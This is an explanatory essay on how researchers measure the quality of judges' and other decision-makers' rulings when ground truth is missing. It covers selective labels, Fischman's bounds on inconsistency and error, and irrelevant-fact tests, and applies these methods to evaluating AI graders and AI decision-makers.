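# How researchers judge judges, and what their methods offer the evaluation of AI

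## Three ways a decision can lack a right answer to check it against

Economists and legal scholars have long tried to measure how well judges, asylum officers, loan officers and examiners decide cases. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that match the right answers. Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, a trusted record of those answers. A post office testing a machine that reads handwritten postcodes has such a record, because staff can read the envelopes themselves. A court assessing how well its judges set bail has at best a partial record, and an asylum tribunal has none.

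AI systems now do this kind of work in two roles. An AI decision-maker decides a case or recommends a decision, as a judge would. The American Arbitration Association, which resolves disputes outside the courts, has developed an AI-driven platform for arbitration, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, University of Chicago Law School's account of a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. An AI grader scores the work of other AI systems or of people. The law school's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that Posner ran the exams from his contracts course through ChatGPT months after grading them himself, and that the two sets of grades correlated very highly.

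Computer scientists call an AI grader an "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). The name can be confusing because a grader doesn't decide anyone's case. While a decision-maker's mistakes affect the parties, a grader's mistakes mislead people about the work it scores, so a bad grader can make a bad system look good.

For both roles, ground truth can be missing in three ways. In bail and lending, later events show whether a decision was wise, but only for people who were released or received a loan. In asylum and sentencing, no later event shows who was right, so an evaluator can only compare the decision with other people's. On a close legal question or the merit of a research proposal, competent people disagree about the standard itself.

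### When only one decision reveals the outcome

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a problem he met as a graduate student while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in making very small loans. The company's data came from human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, D'Amour could check whether the borrower repaid. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Bail decisions have the same gap, because a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave the gap its name.

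An accuracy score needs an outcome for every case, and here the outcomes for jailed defendants are missing. Estimating them from released defendants with the same age, charges and criminal history may well understate the jailed defendants' risk, because judges also react to things that no file contains. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, mention expressions of remorse and gang tattoos.

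Statisticians describe the gap with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what would happen in a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. If Judge Ames would release a defendant and Judge Bell would detain him, the defendant has one potential outcome under release and another under detention, but we only ever see the outcome of the decision that was made. In D'Amour's notation, Y(0) is the outcome under the favorable decision, such as approving a loan or releasing a defendant. It equals 1 if the borrower would default or the defendant would do harm, and 0 if not. Researchers don't need to study the outcome under refusal, because an applicant who is refused a loan can't default on it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) define a correct decision as approving when Y(0) is 0 and refusing when it is 1. Their definition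 assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision, not on whether a person or a program made it.

Ames and Bell can also illustrate how the blanks affect a score. Suppose they work in the same courthouse, where a lottery assigns each of them 100 defendants. This random assignment gives them comparable mixes of cases, so any gap in their release rates larger than chance would produce must come from the judges. If Bell instead worked the nights when police bring in people arrested for violent crimes, the gap could come from the cases. Ames releases 80 of her defendants and Bell releases 60 of his. Leniency is the share of comparable cases in which a decision-maker gives the favorable decision, so Ames's leniency is 80% and Bell's is 60%.

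In this example, exactly 20 of the 100 defendants in each group would do harm if released, which no real court could know. In bail decisions, a false negative is releasing someone who does harm, and a false positive is detaining someone who would not have done any.

| | Ames | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 60 |
| Released and did harm (false negatives) | 12 | 6 |
| Detained but harmless (false positives) | 12 | 26 |
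| Correct decisions out of 100 | 76 | 68 |

The court's files contain only the false negatives. Bell looks like the better judge in those files because 90% of his releases went well, compared with 85% of hers, but she ranks higher in the full count.

Even the full count is a poor guide, because a judge who released everybody would be right 80 times out of 100, more often than either Ames or Bell. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point with a rarer harm. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Accuracy also treats both errors as equally bad, and few people think they are. With these numbers, Bell does less damage than Ames if one harmful release is worse than about two and a third needless detentions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that ideological differences among judges can be read this way, with stricter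 judges accepting more false positives to avoid false negatives and lenient judges doing the reverse. The two errors also often harm different people. In lending, as D'Amour notes, defaults hurt the lender, while a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant and does not appear in the data.

Several methods for comparing judges also assume monotonicity, which means that a more lenient decision-maker approves every case a stricter one would approve. If this holds here, Ames would release everyone Bell releases and 20 more people per hundred. Her six extra false negatives would all be among those 20, so about 30% of the defendants on whom the judges differ would do harm if released. But Ames may be more lenient than Bell on drug charges and stricter on domestic violence. She might then release 30 people he would detain, and detain 10 he would release. The totals would still be 80 and 60, but the six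 extra harms would be a net difference between those two groups and would not give the rate of harm in either. The court cannot tell from its files whether monotonicity holds, because each defendant goes before only one of the two judges.

In bail cases, the recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Researchers usually measure reoffending by rearrest or a new conviction, but many crimes go unreported, and the number recorded varies with police resources. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies of missed court dates more.

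### When no later event shows who was right

An asylum officer has to decide whether a claimant would be in danger at home. If she stays, nobody learns whether she would have been. If the officer sends her back, the authorities seldom track what happens to her. Sentencing is harder to check, because it is difficult to say what event would show that four years was right and three years wrong. Reoffending is relevant, but judges ordinarily weigh retribution and deterrence as well. An evaluator who scored sentences by reoffending alone would mark a judge as mistaken for pursuing a lawful aim that the score leaves out. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, and it is one reason they like to study bail in places where judges must by law consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

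An evaluator can still compare the decisions of different officials, which is informative if the cases were assigned at random. Suppose two judges, Ames and Bell, each receive 100 asylum claims by lottery, and Ames grants 60 while Bell grants 20. That gap is too big to be luck, so if the law has one right answer for each claim, at least one of the judges is often wrong. The evaluator can't tell which one from the grant rates alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation among judges despite random assignment.

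Researchers could still compute an accuracy score from such data by treating the usual decision as the right one. If most of the tribunal decides as Bell does, every extra grant by Ames would then count as an error. But this score measures conformity, so a tribunal whose members all made the same mistakes would still score highly.

### When people dispute the standard

Knowing every fact about an asylum claimant's future would settle whether the claimant is in danger, but some disagreements would remain even if all the facts were known. In his lecture, Posner gave the example of a US appellate judge who consulted an AI model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. More facts about the trampoline would not settle that question. Legal scholars call a question indeterminate when the governing standard does not require a single answer.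 Sentencing is a borderline case, because judges may agree on the facts of a crime but disagree about the purpose of punishment.

Research proposals raise the same difficulty outside the law. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussion, it was 68% when only strongly confident preferences were counted. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77%.

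Dropping the contested comparisons was a sensible way to make the labels more reliable, but it limits what the test can show. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, which is informative about pairs on which researchers mostly agree and much less so about the rest. The discussions also showed that researchers disagreed for different reasons. Some differed over whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal, and both kinds of disagreement look the same in a tally of split votes.

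### Agreement with people as a stand-in

Most evaluation of AI judgment in 2026 nevertheless measures agreement with people. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that evaluators typically score AI against human labels as though each question had one correct or preferred answer.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a careful version for AI graders. Senior experts explain how they assess an answer, and a small team turns the interviews into written standards. Other experts apply the standards to a set of AI responses to produce the "gold" labels. Engineers then adjust the grader until it matches those labels about as well as experts agree with each other, or until it stops improving. Where experts reasonably disagree, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The vote gives the grader a definite target,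 but the gold set then contains only one of the experts' two answers.

Researchers often test a grader just as directly before accepting it. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabeled a sample of the AI graders' decisions without seeing the graders' labels. The graders passed because they agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

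Researchers compare AI decision-makers with people in much the same way. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared the decisions of three models with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with invented cases. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 questions about what counts as reasonable conduct to 26 models and to human participants. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones but varied less and leaned more toward governments and corporations, a difference that overall agreement can hide.

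Sometimes the human labels are wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) had participants diagnose medical images with and without AI help. Against the dataset's original labels, unaided participants were right 60.4% of the time, and AI help seemed to improve accuracy substantially. The researchers then rescored the same answers against an independent radiologist standard, which changed the labels and retained only some of the images. On those images, unaided accuracy was 78.4%, and the benefit of AI was smaller and less consistent. Even 78.4% is barely above the 77.8% that participants would have scored by always giving the more common diagnosis.

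Other decisions have no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace part of the problem to the rating form. Three raters might all think that a rude joke could fairly count as toxic or as harmless. If the form allows only Yes or No and two of them happen to tick Yes, the gold label becomes Yes. A grader that answers No then loses a point for a view that all three raters find reasonable. When Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to rate toxicity, the grader chosen by the usual check performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable.

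A grader's errors can also raise its agreement with humans. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on executives' decisions, the AI grader's scores correlated with human scores more strongly than the humans' scores did with each other. The grader had overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and this wider spread strengthened the correlation. So a grader can agree with humans as well as they agree with each other and still give the wrong scores.

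The AI may also be better than the people who supply the labels. If human judges decide 80% of a set of cases correctly, an AI that got every case right would agree with them only 80% of the time, while one that copied their decisions, including the mistakes, would agree with them every time. Posner described something similar in his lecture. On a problem about which jurisdiction's law applies, human judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistake.

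It is not always clear whether a model or a human judge decides better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to professional judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not. The judges were swayed by the portrait and not by precedent. GPT-4o would score poorly if it were graded on agreement with the judges, although many people would say that it followed the law and the judges did not. Posner is unsure that this is a strength. He said that law students also stick rigidly to the rules, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. The experiment measures a difference in behavior, and calling that difference an error requires a view about what judges are for.

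Collecting more opinions does not remove the problem. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) states, "Disagreement statistics among evaluators cannot say which verdict is correct." For that study, two people labeled 120 episodes of AI agents at work without seeing any of the automated verdicts. Although both read the same policy document, they found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an agent had complied. Statistical models, such as the one in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, can estimate which graders are more reliable from their verdicts alone, but they have to assume something about how errors arise.

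An evaluator therefore needs different data in each situation. One test that works in all of them is to change a fact that should not matter, such as how likable the defendant seems, and check whether the decision changes.

| What is missing | Examples | Data an evaluator needs | Methods that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome, for cases decided one way | Bail, loans | Outcomes of approved cases, with random assignment of cases to decision-makers or of AI advice to cases | Corrections for selective labels; comparisons of lenient and strict decision-makers; models of skill; randomized trials; irrelevant-fact tests |
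| Any outcome that shows who was right | Asylum, sentencing | Several people's decisions on identical or randomly assigned cases; appeal records | Bounds on error from disagreement; reversal rates; irrelevant-fact tests |
| An agreed standard | Close legal questions, research proposals | Several independent ratings of each case, with room for more than one reasonable answer | Measures of disagreement that allow for indeterminacy; irrelevant-fact tests |

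## Measuring disagreement and the least error it implies

When no later event shows who was right, an evaluator has only the decisions to compare. The simplest way to compare them is to give several judges the same file. In a study published in 1974, 50 federal judges in the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) read identical presentence reports, which describe the crime and the offender, and each proposed a sentence. In one case the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose three years. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) note in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that the sentences differed across the whole range, so a few eccentric judges could not account for the result.

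Sentencing on paper is artificial because the judges hear no lawyers and send nobody to prison, so Anderson and colleagues studied real sentences. Many federal districts assign cases to judges at random, which makes the average sentences of judges in the same office comparable. In 1986–87, two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, confined judges to a grid of 258 boxes, each with a narrow range of sentences whose top is 25% above its bottom. In 1988–93, the difference between two typical judges was about 11%, or 3.9 months.

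The gap shrank by about a third in percentage terms but only by a fifth in months. The figures imply that the average sentence rose from about 29 months to about 35, so even the smaller percentage meant a good deal of extra time for a defendant assigned the harsher judge. The Guidelines may not have caused the whole reduction, because Congress introduced many mandatory minimum sentences in the same period. Some of the discretion may also have moved to prosecutors, whom Anderson and colleagues did not study. One prosecutor might bring charges that require a ten-year sentence, while another might charge the same defendant in a way that leads to five.

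Asylum decisions differ even more. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag documented large disparities among US immigration judges. They accepted that tighter bureaucratic control would make judges more consistent but opposed it, partly because it might also make more decisions wrong.

Consistency and correctness can move in opposite directions. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so they never disagree. If a third judge joins them and decides every case correctly, two of the three pairs of judges now disagree on every case, yet the share of wrong decisions falls from 100% to 67%.

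### Why equal approval rates do not prove agreement

Most studies of disparity compare how often judges reach a given result. A gap in those rates proves that the judges disagree about some cases, but the absence of a gap proves very little. Fischman gives the example of two judges who each rule for the plaintiff in half of their cases. Despite their equal rates, they would never disagree if they favored the plaintiff in the same half, always disagree if they did so in opposite halves, and disagree half the time if both tossed coins.

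The evaluator wants to know the inconsistency, which is the probability that two decision-makers would decide the same case differently. Researchers can rarely observe it in courts, because each case usually goes before one judge. But the decision-makers' approval rates set upper and lower bounds on it.

Suppose one judge approves a share p of cases, another approves a share q, and both would approve a share b. Only the first would approve p − b of the cases, and only the second would approve q − b, so they disagree on p + q − 2b. With random assignment, an evaluator can estimate p and q from the court's records. The overlap b remains unknown, but it can't be larger than the stricter judge's approval rate. Disagreement is smallest when b equals that rate, which means the stricter judge approves nothing that the more lenient one would refuse. The lower bound on their disagreement is therefore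 the gap between p and q.

Disagreement is greatest when the two judges' approvals overlap as little as possible. If their approval rates, p and q, add up to 100% or less, the approvals need not overlap, and the judges can disagree on at most p + q of the cases. If the rates add up to more than 100%, some approvals must overlap, and the judges can disagree on at most 200% − p − q.

Fischman checked these bounds on two US Supreme Court justices, whose disagreements can be counted directly because they vote on the same cases. Between the 2000 and 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone imply that they disagreed in at least 33% of cases and at most 91%. Their actual votes were as follows:

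| | Thomas conservative | Thomas liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Ginsburg conservative | 34% | 4% |
| Ginsburg liberal | 37% | 25% |

Thomas and Ginsburg disagreed in 41% of cases. The lower bound would have been exact if monotonicity had held, meaning that Thomas never voted liberal when Ginsburg voted conservative. He did so in 4% of cases. This raised their disagreement by eight points because, with each justice's overall share of liberal votes fixed, every case in which only Thomas voted liberal requires one more in which only Ginsburg did.

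The true value here was close to the lower bound, but that shouldn't be expected everywhere. Fischman thinks that judges will come closer to monotonicity when the cases concern a single area of law. How outcomes are coded also affects how informative the bounds are. A judge who is reluctant to side with employees in ordinary discrimination cases may be the most sympathetic to claims of reverse discrimination, so the bounds are less informative if both are coded as wins for the employee.

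### Four reviewers and their mistakes

The method also works with more than two people. Suppose a foundation assigns research proposals at random to four reviewers, who handle equal numbers and approve 20%, 30%, 35% and 55% of them. Across the six possible pairs of reviewers, the approval rates differ by 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 35 percentage points, an average of 18.3. So two reviewers picked at random would disagree about a randomly chosen proposal at least 18.3% of the time.

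Disagreement is greatest when the approvals are spread as evenly as possible over the proposals. The four reviewers' approval rates add up to 140%, or 1.4 approvals per proposal, so 60% of proposals would get one approval and 40% would get two. One approval makes three of the six pairs of reviewers disagree, and two approvals make four pairs disagree, so the upper bound on average pairwise disagreement is 56.7%. Averaging the six pairwise upper bounds would give 70%, which is too high because at least two of any three people must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, so the pairs can't all reach their upper bounds at once.

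Inconsistency therefore lies between 18.3% and 56.7%. To say anything about mistakes, the evaluator has to add an assumption about the standard.

If every proposal has a right answer and a perfect reviewer would approve 30%, the reviewer who approves 20% must be wrong on at least 10% of proposals, since she approves too few even if every approval is deserved. The reviewer who approves 55% must be wrong on at least 25%, the one who approves 35% on at least 5%, and the one who approves 30% might never be wrong. These minimums average 10%. Nobody knows the perfect reviewer's approval rate, but any rate between 30% and 35% gives the same average, and any rate outside that range gives a higher one. So if every proposal has a right answer, at least 10% of the decisions are wrong.

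The real error rate could be far higher. If we reversed every right answer in the set that makes the reviewers look best, 90% of their decisions would be wrong. The approval rates would stay the same, so they can't rule this out, though it is hard to believe of a competent panel.

Suppose that some proposals are indeterminate, so that a reviewer may approve or reject them without being wrong. If the standard requires approval of 30% of proposals and leaves another 5% indeterminate, any approval rate from 30% to 35% is compatible with perfect judgment. Only the strictest reviewer and the most lenient one are then certain to be making mistakes, and the least average error falls to 7.5%. It falls further as the indeterminate share grows.

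| Share of proposals that are indeterminate | Least share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 15% | 5% |
| 25% | 2.5% |
| 35% | 0% |

Fischman calls the line through such points an indeterminacy-error curve. Any combination below the line is impossible given the approval rates. If no reviewer is ever wrong, at least 35% of the proposals must be indeterminate, which is the gap between the approval rates of the strictest and most lenient reviewers. It also follows that at most 65% of the proposals can be easy, in the sense that all four reviewers would decide them alike.

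The curve is useful because people who disagree about the nature of law can still accept it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that every case has a right answer, which corresponds to the top row of the table. A skeptic who thinks that law is whatever judges decide cannot say that judges get the law wrong, and so must accept the bottom row. The approval rates do not show which view is right, but anyone who holds either view must accept the number it implies, and other people can judge how plausible that number is.

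### Asylum claims in New York

In his draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Fischman applied the method to 2,593 claims by Chinese asylum seekers in New York's immigration court in 2003. He restricted the data to one court, one year and one nationality so that the judges' caseloads would be comparable. He also left out claims raised during deportation proceedings. Many of those applicants were in detention, and the court may not have assigned their cases at random.

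Some applicants abandoned or withdrew their claims, and they were more likely to do so when they were assigned a strict judge. Many researchers drop such cases, but doing so here would have made the strict judges look more lenient than they were, so Fischman counted the claims as refusals. An evaluator of AI decision-makers faces the same choice when a model declines to answer. If the model declines mostly in cases it would otherwise reject, leaving those cases out will inflate its approval rate.

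Twenty-seven judges each decided at least 50 of the claims. The strictest granted asylum in 2% of cases and the most lenient in 89%, with the others spread fairly evenly between them. Average inconsistency was between 28.8% and 51.7%. If every claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If the law left 20% of the claims open, at least 10% of the decisions were still wrong. The judges could have made no mistakes only if the law left at least 84% of the claims open.

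These numbers are large, but their meaning depends on why asylum judges disagree. Judges may differ over what the statute means by a "well-founded fear of persecution", or over whether an applicant is telling the truth. Fischman's measures cover both, so a claim can count as indeterminate because the evidence is thin, even if the legal rule is clear. The remedy depends on the source of the disagreement. Better training should reduce plain mistakes, but it is less clear how it would help with a claim that the law leaves open, or why an appeal court's preference should count for more than the first judge's in such a case.

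Small samples can create the appearance of disagreement. Suppose two reviewers would each approve exactly half of all proposals, and each decides 50. Their observed approval rates will differ by about eight percentage points on average, by chance alone. An evaluator who did not correct for chance would report a lower bound on disagreement of 8% when the true lower bound is zero. Fischman corrects for this by drawing many simulated samples from his data, but warns that the correction may be inadequate when samples are small and the judges are nearly equal in leniency.

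Information about the cases can narrow the bounds. Suppose half of the foundation's proposals are in biology and half in physics. One reviewer approves 80% of the biology proposals and 20% of the physics proposals, and another does the reverse. Each approves 50% overall, so the lower bound on their disagreement is zero. But within each subject their rates differ by 60 points, so they must disagree on at least 60% of proposals. An evaluator who knows the subjects should always compute the bounds for each one and then average them, because the result is never wider than the original bounds.

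Even so, the bounds are often too wide to show whether a reform has worked. If inconsistency was between 25% and 50% before new guidelines and between 20% and 45% afterwards, it may have fallen or risen. Fischman suggests asking judges to decide the same sample of cases, though this would be artificial, as the 1974 study was. He also suggests using sentencing councils, in which several judges independently recommend a sentence for a real offender before they discuss it. Appeals are another source of evidence, which Norris has used to study refugee decisions.

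### When several AI models decide every case

Most of this difficulty disappears with AI systems, because several models can decide every case under identical conditions without seeing one another's answers. Fischman could only imagine this idealized experiment for judges. The evaluator can count disagreements directly, as with Thomas and Ginsburg, and does not need random assignment to compare models.

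The votes also give a better figure for the least error. If a proposal has a right answer and four models split three to one, at least one is wrong; if they split two and two, exactly two are wrong. The evaluator finds the least error rate by adding up the minority votes and dividing by the total number of votes. To see how much the votes can add, suppose four models decide the same 100 proposals, with the approval rates of the four reviewers above. Both patterns in the table fit those rates.

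| | Models share one ranking | Approvals spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| No model approves | 45 | 0 |
| One approves | 20 | 60 |
| Two approve | 5 | 40 |
| Three approve | 10 | 0 |
| All four approve | 20 | 0 |
| Average inconsistency | 18.3% | 56.7% |
| Least share of decisions that are wrong | 10% | 35% |

The models in the left-hand column agree about which proposals are stronger and differ only in how strong a proposal must be for them to approve it. In the right-hand column, the models are never unanimous on any proposal. Someone who knew only the approval rates could not tell the two panels apart and would have to report the 10% that applies to both.

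The least error does not include errors that all the models share. In the left-hand column, the models decide 65 proposals unanimously, and these add nothing to the least error. But if all four models are too easily impressed by confident writing, they may unanimously approve 20 bad proposals, like Fischman's two judges who are always wrong together. Adding a fifth model with the same weakness would make the panel look more reliable. Some statistical models try to estimate how far graders' errors are correlated, but they need assumptions that researchers cannot test using the votes.

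Fischman assumes for simplicity that a judge would always decide a given case the same way, and notes that if decisions vary, his results hold for expected rates. The assumption can be badly wrong for AI graders, because the same model may answer the same question differently on another occasion. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that graders' scores varied so much from run to run that in the worst case they were almost arbitrary. The order in which a grader reads the material can also matter. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two research proposals moved models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

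An evaluator should therefore run each model several times on each case. If a grader approves a proposal in 80% of runs, two runs will disagree 32% of the time. If the proposal has a right answer, we also know, without a second grader, that the grader is wrong in at least 20% of its runs. Taking the majority over many runs would make the grader approve consistently, but this is an improvement only if approval is right.

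### Asking raters which answers are acceptable

On Fischman's curve, the share of indeterminate cases is an assumption. An evaluator who collects ratings can gather some evidence about it by asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons a question might lack a single answer. The instruction may give too little context (ambiguity), or a concept such as "stereotype" may have no clear definition (vagueness). More context may resolve ambiguity, but a vague concept needs a better definition, and people may not agree on one.

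Guerdan and colleagues trace the variation in human ratings to three causes. Raters interpret the item differently, they make mistakes, and some have to choose between answers they find equally good because the form allows only one. A count of Yes and No votes doesn't separate these causes.

Suppose 100 people rate a comment for toxicity. Thirty think it is clearly toxic, 30 think it clearly is not, and 40 think either answer is reasonable. If the form makes everyone choose and those 40 all tick Yes, the result is 70 to 30 for toxic. If they all tick No, it is 30 to 70. The gold label can therefore change without anyone changing their opinion of the comment.

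Guerdan and colleagues express this as a chain of probabilities. They start with the share of raters who would accept each set of answers, then apply the chance of a slip and the chance that a rater picks each answer from the set, which gives the distribution of votes. To infer the raters' real opinions from the votes, an evaluator needs to know how people choose when they accept both answers. Ordinary Yes-or-No data do not include this information, but an evaluator can get it by collecting some ratings in which people may mark both answers.

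The final version of their work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the experiment to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Validation with single-answer ratings sometimes selected a grader that performed worse than the one their method selected, by 31% in the worst case they found. An evaluator whose questions nearly always have one acceptable answer should expect a much smaller loss.

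Raters can misjudge whether both answers are acceptable. A careless rater may mark both to avoid thinking, and an overconfident one may fail to see that another answer is defensible. If 40% of raters accept either answer, that is better evidence than a guess about how many cases the law or the policy leaves open, but it does not show that the share is 40%.

### Facts and violations

Some disagreement comes from the question rather than from the case or the rater. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), participants judged photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, along with comments from online forums, against invented rules. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in the rule for meals. One group saw the rule and said whether the item violated it. Another group did not see the rule and said only whether each feature was present.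 The researchers recorded a violation whenever a participant in the second group marked at least one prohibited feature.

The two groups produced different results, so judging a violation involves more than finding the facts. Each setting had 2,000 items, and each item had 20 participants from each group. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. People were usually less willing to say that someone had broken a rule than to mark the facts that would make it a violation.

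The gap between the two groups was widest where people disagreed. The groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the meals, and to about 63% of the meals on which the fact-finding group was divided. Telling that group what the labels were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office, did not close the gap.

Part of the difference may come from the design. A participant who lists features has three chances to trigger a violation, while one who sees the rule makes a single decision. Balagopalan and colleagues did find that participants who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 features less often. But these participants marked the features afterwards, as reasons for their decision, so those who had found no violation had little reason to mark any.

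The wording of the question can change the labels, and a system trained on them reproduces the difference. Classifiers trained on the factual labels found more violations than people did in all four settings. The same problem could arise when an AI grader fills in a checklist while human experts give an overall verdict. Some of their disagreement would then come from the checklist, and the evaluator could mistake it for bad judgment by the grader or for indeterminacy in the cases. Asking the grader and the experts the same question removes that possibility.

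### Agreement on research proposals

*TASTE*, the test of whether AI models can choose the better of two AI safety proposals, shows how these problems combine on a contested task. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 proposals. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers, in two discussion pairs, scored each proposal.

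The rise in agreement from 53% to 68% depended on selecting confident judgments, because discussion did not increase agreement in general. Across all preferences, researchers who had not discussed a proposal with each other agreed only 49% of the time after the discussions. Among preferences held with strong confidence, their agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% is based on 65 comparisons.

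The label for each of the final 92 proposal pairs comes from one confident researcher. Baig and colleagues compared these labels with scores from researchers in the other discussion pair and found 77% agreement. As in the calculation for AI models, if one proposal in each pair really is better, every disagreement contains one mistake, so at least 11.5% of the judgments are wrong. For the unfiltered preferences, with 49% agreement, the minimum is about 25%.

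The labels must contain some of these mistakes, which limits even a perfect judge's score. If the labels and the comparison scores were wrong equally often and independently, 77% agreement would imply that about 13% of the labels are wrong. A judge who always chose the better proposal would then score about 87%. If the researchers share mistaken preferences, more of the labels are wrong and the perfect judge would score lower.

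Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the other models ranged down to 41%. Only Fable 5 scored outside the range that guessing could produce on 92 pairs. A model can score below 50% without preferring worse research. Guessing would often miss 50% by five points in either direction, and a model with a consistent preference that the researchers lack would also score badly.

Baig and colleagues found one such preference. They had told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models still did. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the improvement amounts to about three pairs.

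A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong raises a different objection, that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The data don't show whether more time would have increased agreement among the researchers or revealed that their differences went beyond misreadings.

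The findings differ when results decide the score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended research problems and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried out the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power on average 2.3 times as efficiently as the strongest human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from comparing written proposals, so this does not show that the models were right and the researchers wrong in *TASTE*. Finding that out would require carrying out both projects in each pair.

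## Testing whether irrelevant facts change the decision

An evaluator can test a single judge by checking whether her decisions depend on something that should make no difference, such as the weather or the result of the previous case. This can reveal mistakes that judges share, which comparing them with one another would miss.

Suppose a coin toss determines whether an asylum judge hears each claim in the morning or the afternoon, and she grants 60 of 100 morning claims and 50 of 100 afternoon ones. Leaving chance aside, both groups contain the same number of claims that deserve asylum. If that number is 55, she made at least five mistakes in the morning and five in the afternoon. If it is 60, she made at least ten in the afternoon. Whatever the number is, she made at least ten mistakes in 200 decisions, so her error rate is at least 5%, half the gap between the two grant rates. The evaluator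 still can't tell which claims she got wrong, or whether she is too generous in the morning or too harsh in the afternoon.

The law may allow either answer on some claims. If the whole gap lies among those claims, no single decision is a legal mistake, but applicants with equally good claims still get different answers for no good reason. Finding no gap proves less than finding one, because an irrelevant fact may help some applicants and hurt others, and the two effects can cancel out.

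Researchers test whether irrelevant facts change judges' decisions in two ways. Some search court records for irrelevant facts that vary by chance. These records contain real decisions, but the researchers have to show that nothing relevant varied along with the irrelevant fact. Other researchers run experiments in which different judges get different versions of a case file, identical except for one irrelevant fact. This lets the researchers control what varies, but the judges know their decisions won't send anyone to prison.

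### Streaks in asylum courts, loan offices and baseball

Many people expect chance to even out quickly. A gambler who has seen three heads in a row feels that tails is due, although the odds have not changed. After granting asylum, a judge with the same intuition would expect the next claim to be weak, and might refuse it if the evidence is unclear. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this pattern among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

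US immigration courts assign claims to judges at random, and each judge takes them in order of filing, so one applicant's result should not predict the next one's. Claims may get stronger or weaker over time, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum. They also adjusted for each judge's own average, leaving out the decision in question. Including it could make random decisions look like the gambler's fallacy. If a judge grants five claims out of ten, then for any one grant, only four of the other nine decisions are grants.

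Their data covered 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. The effect grew as Chen and colleagues narrowed the sample:

| Asylum decisions compared | Number | Change in the chance of a grant, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| After a grant rather than a refusal, all judges | 150,357 | −0.5 |
| Leaving out judges with extreme grant rates | 80,733 | −1.1 |
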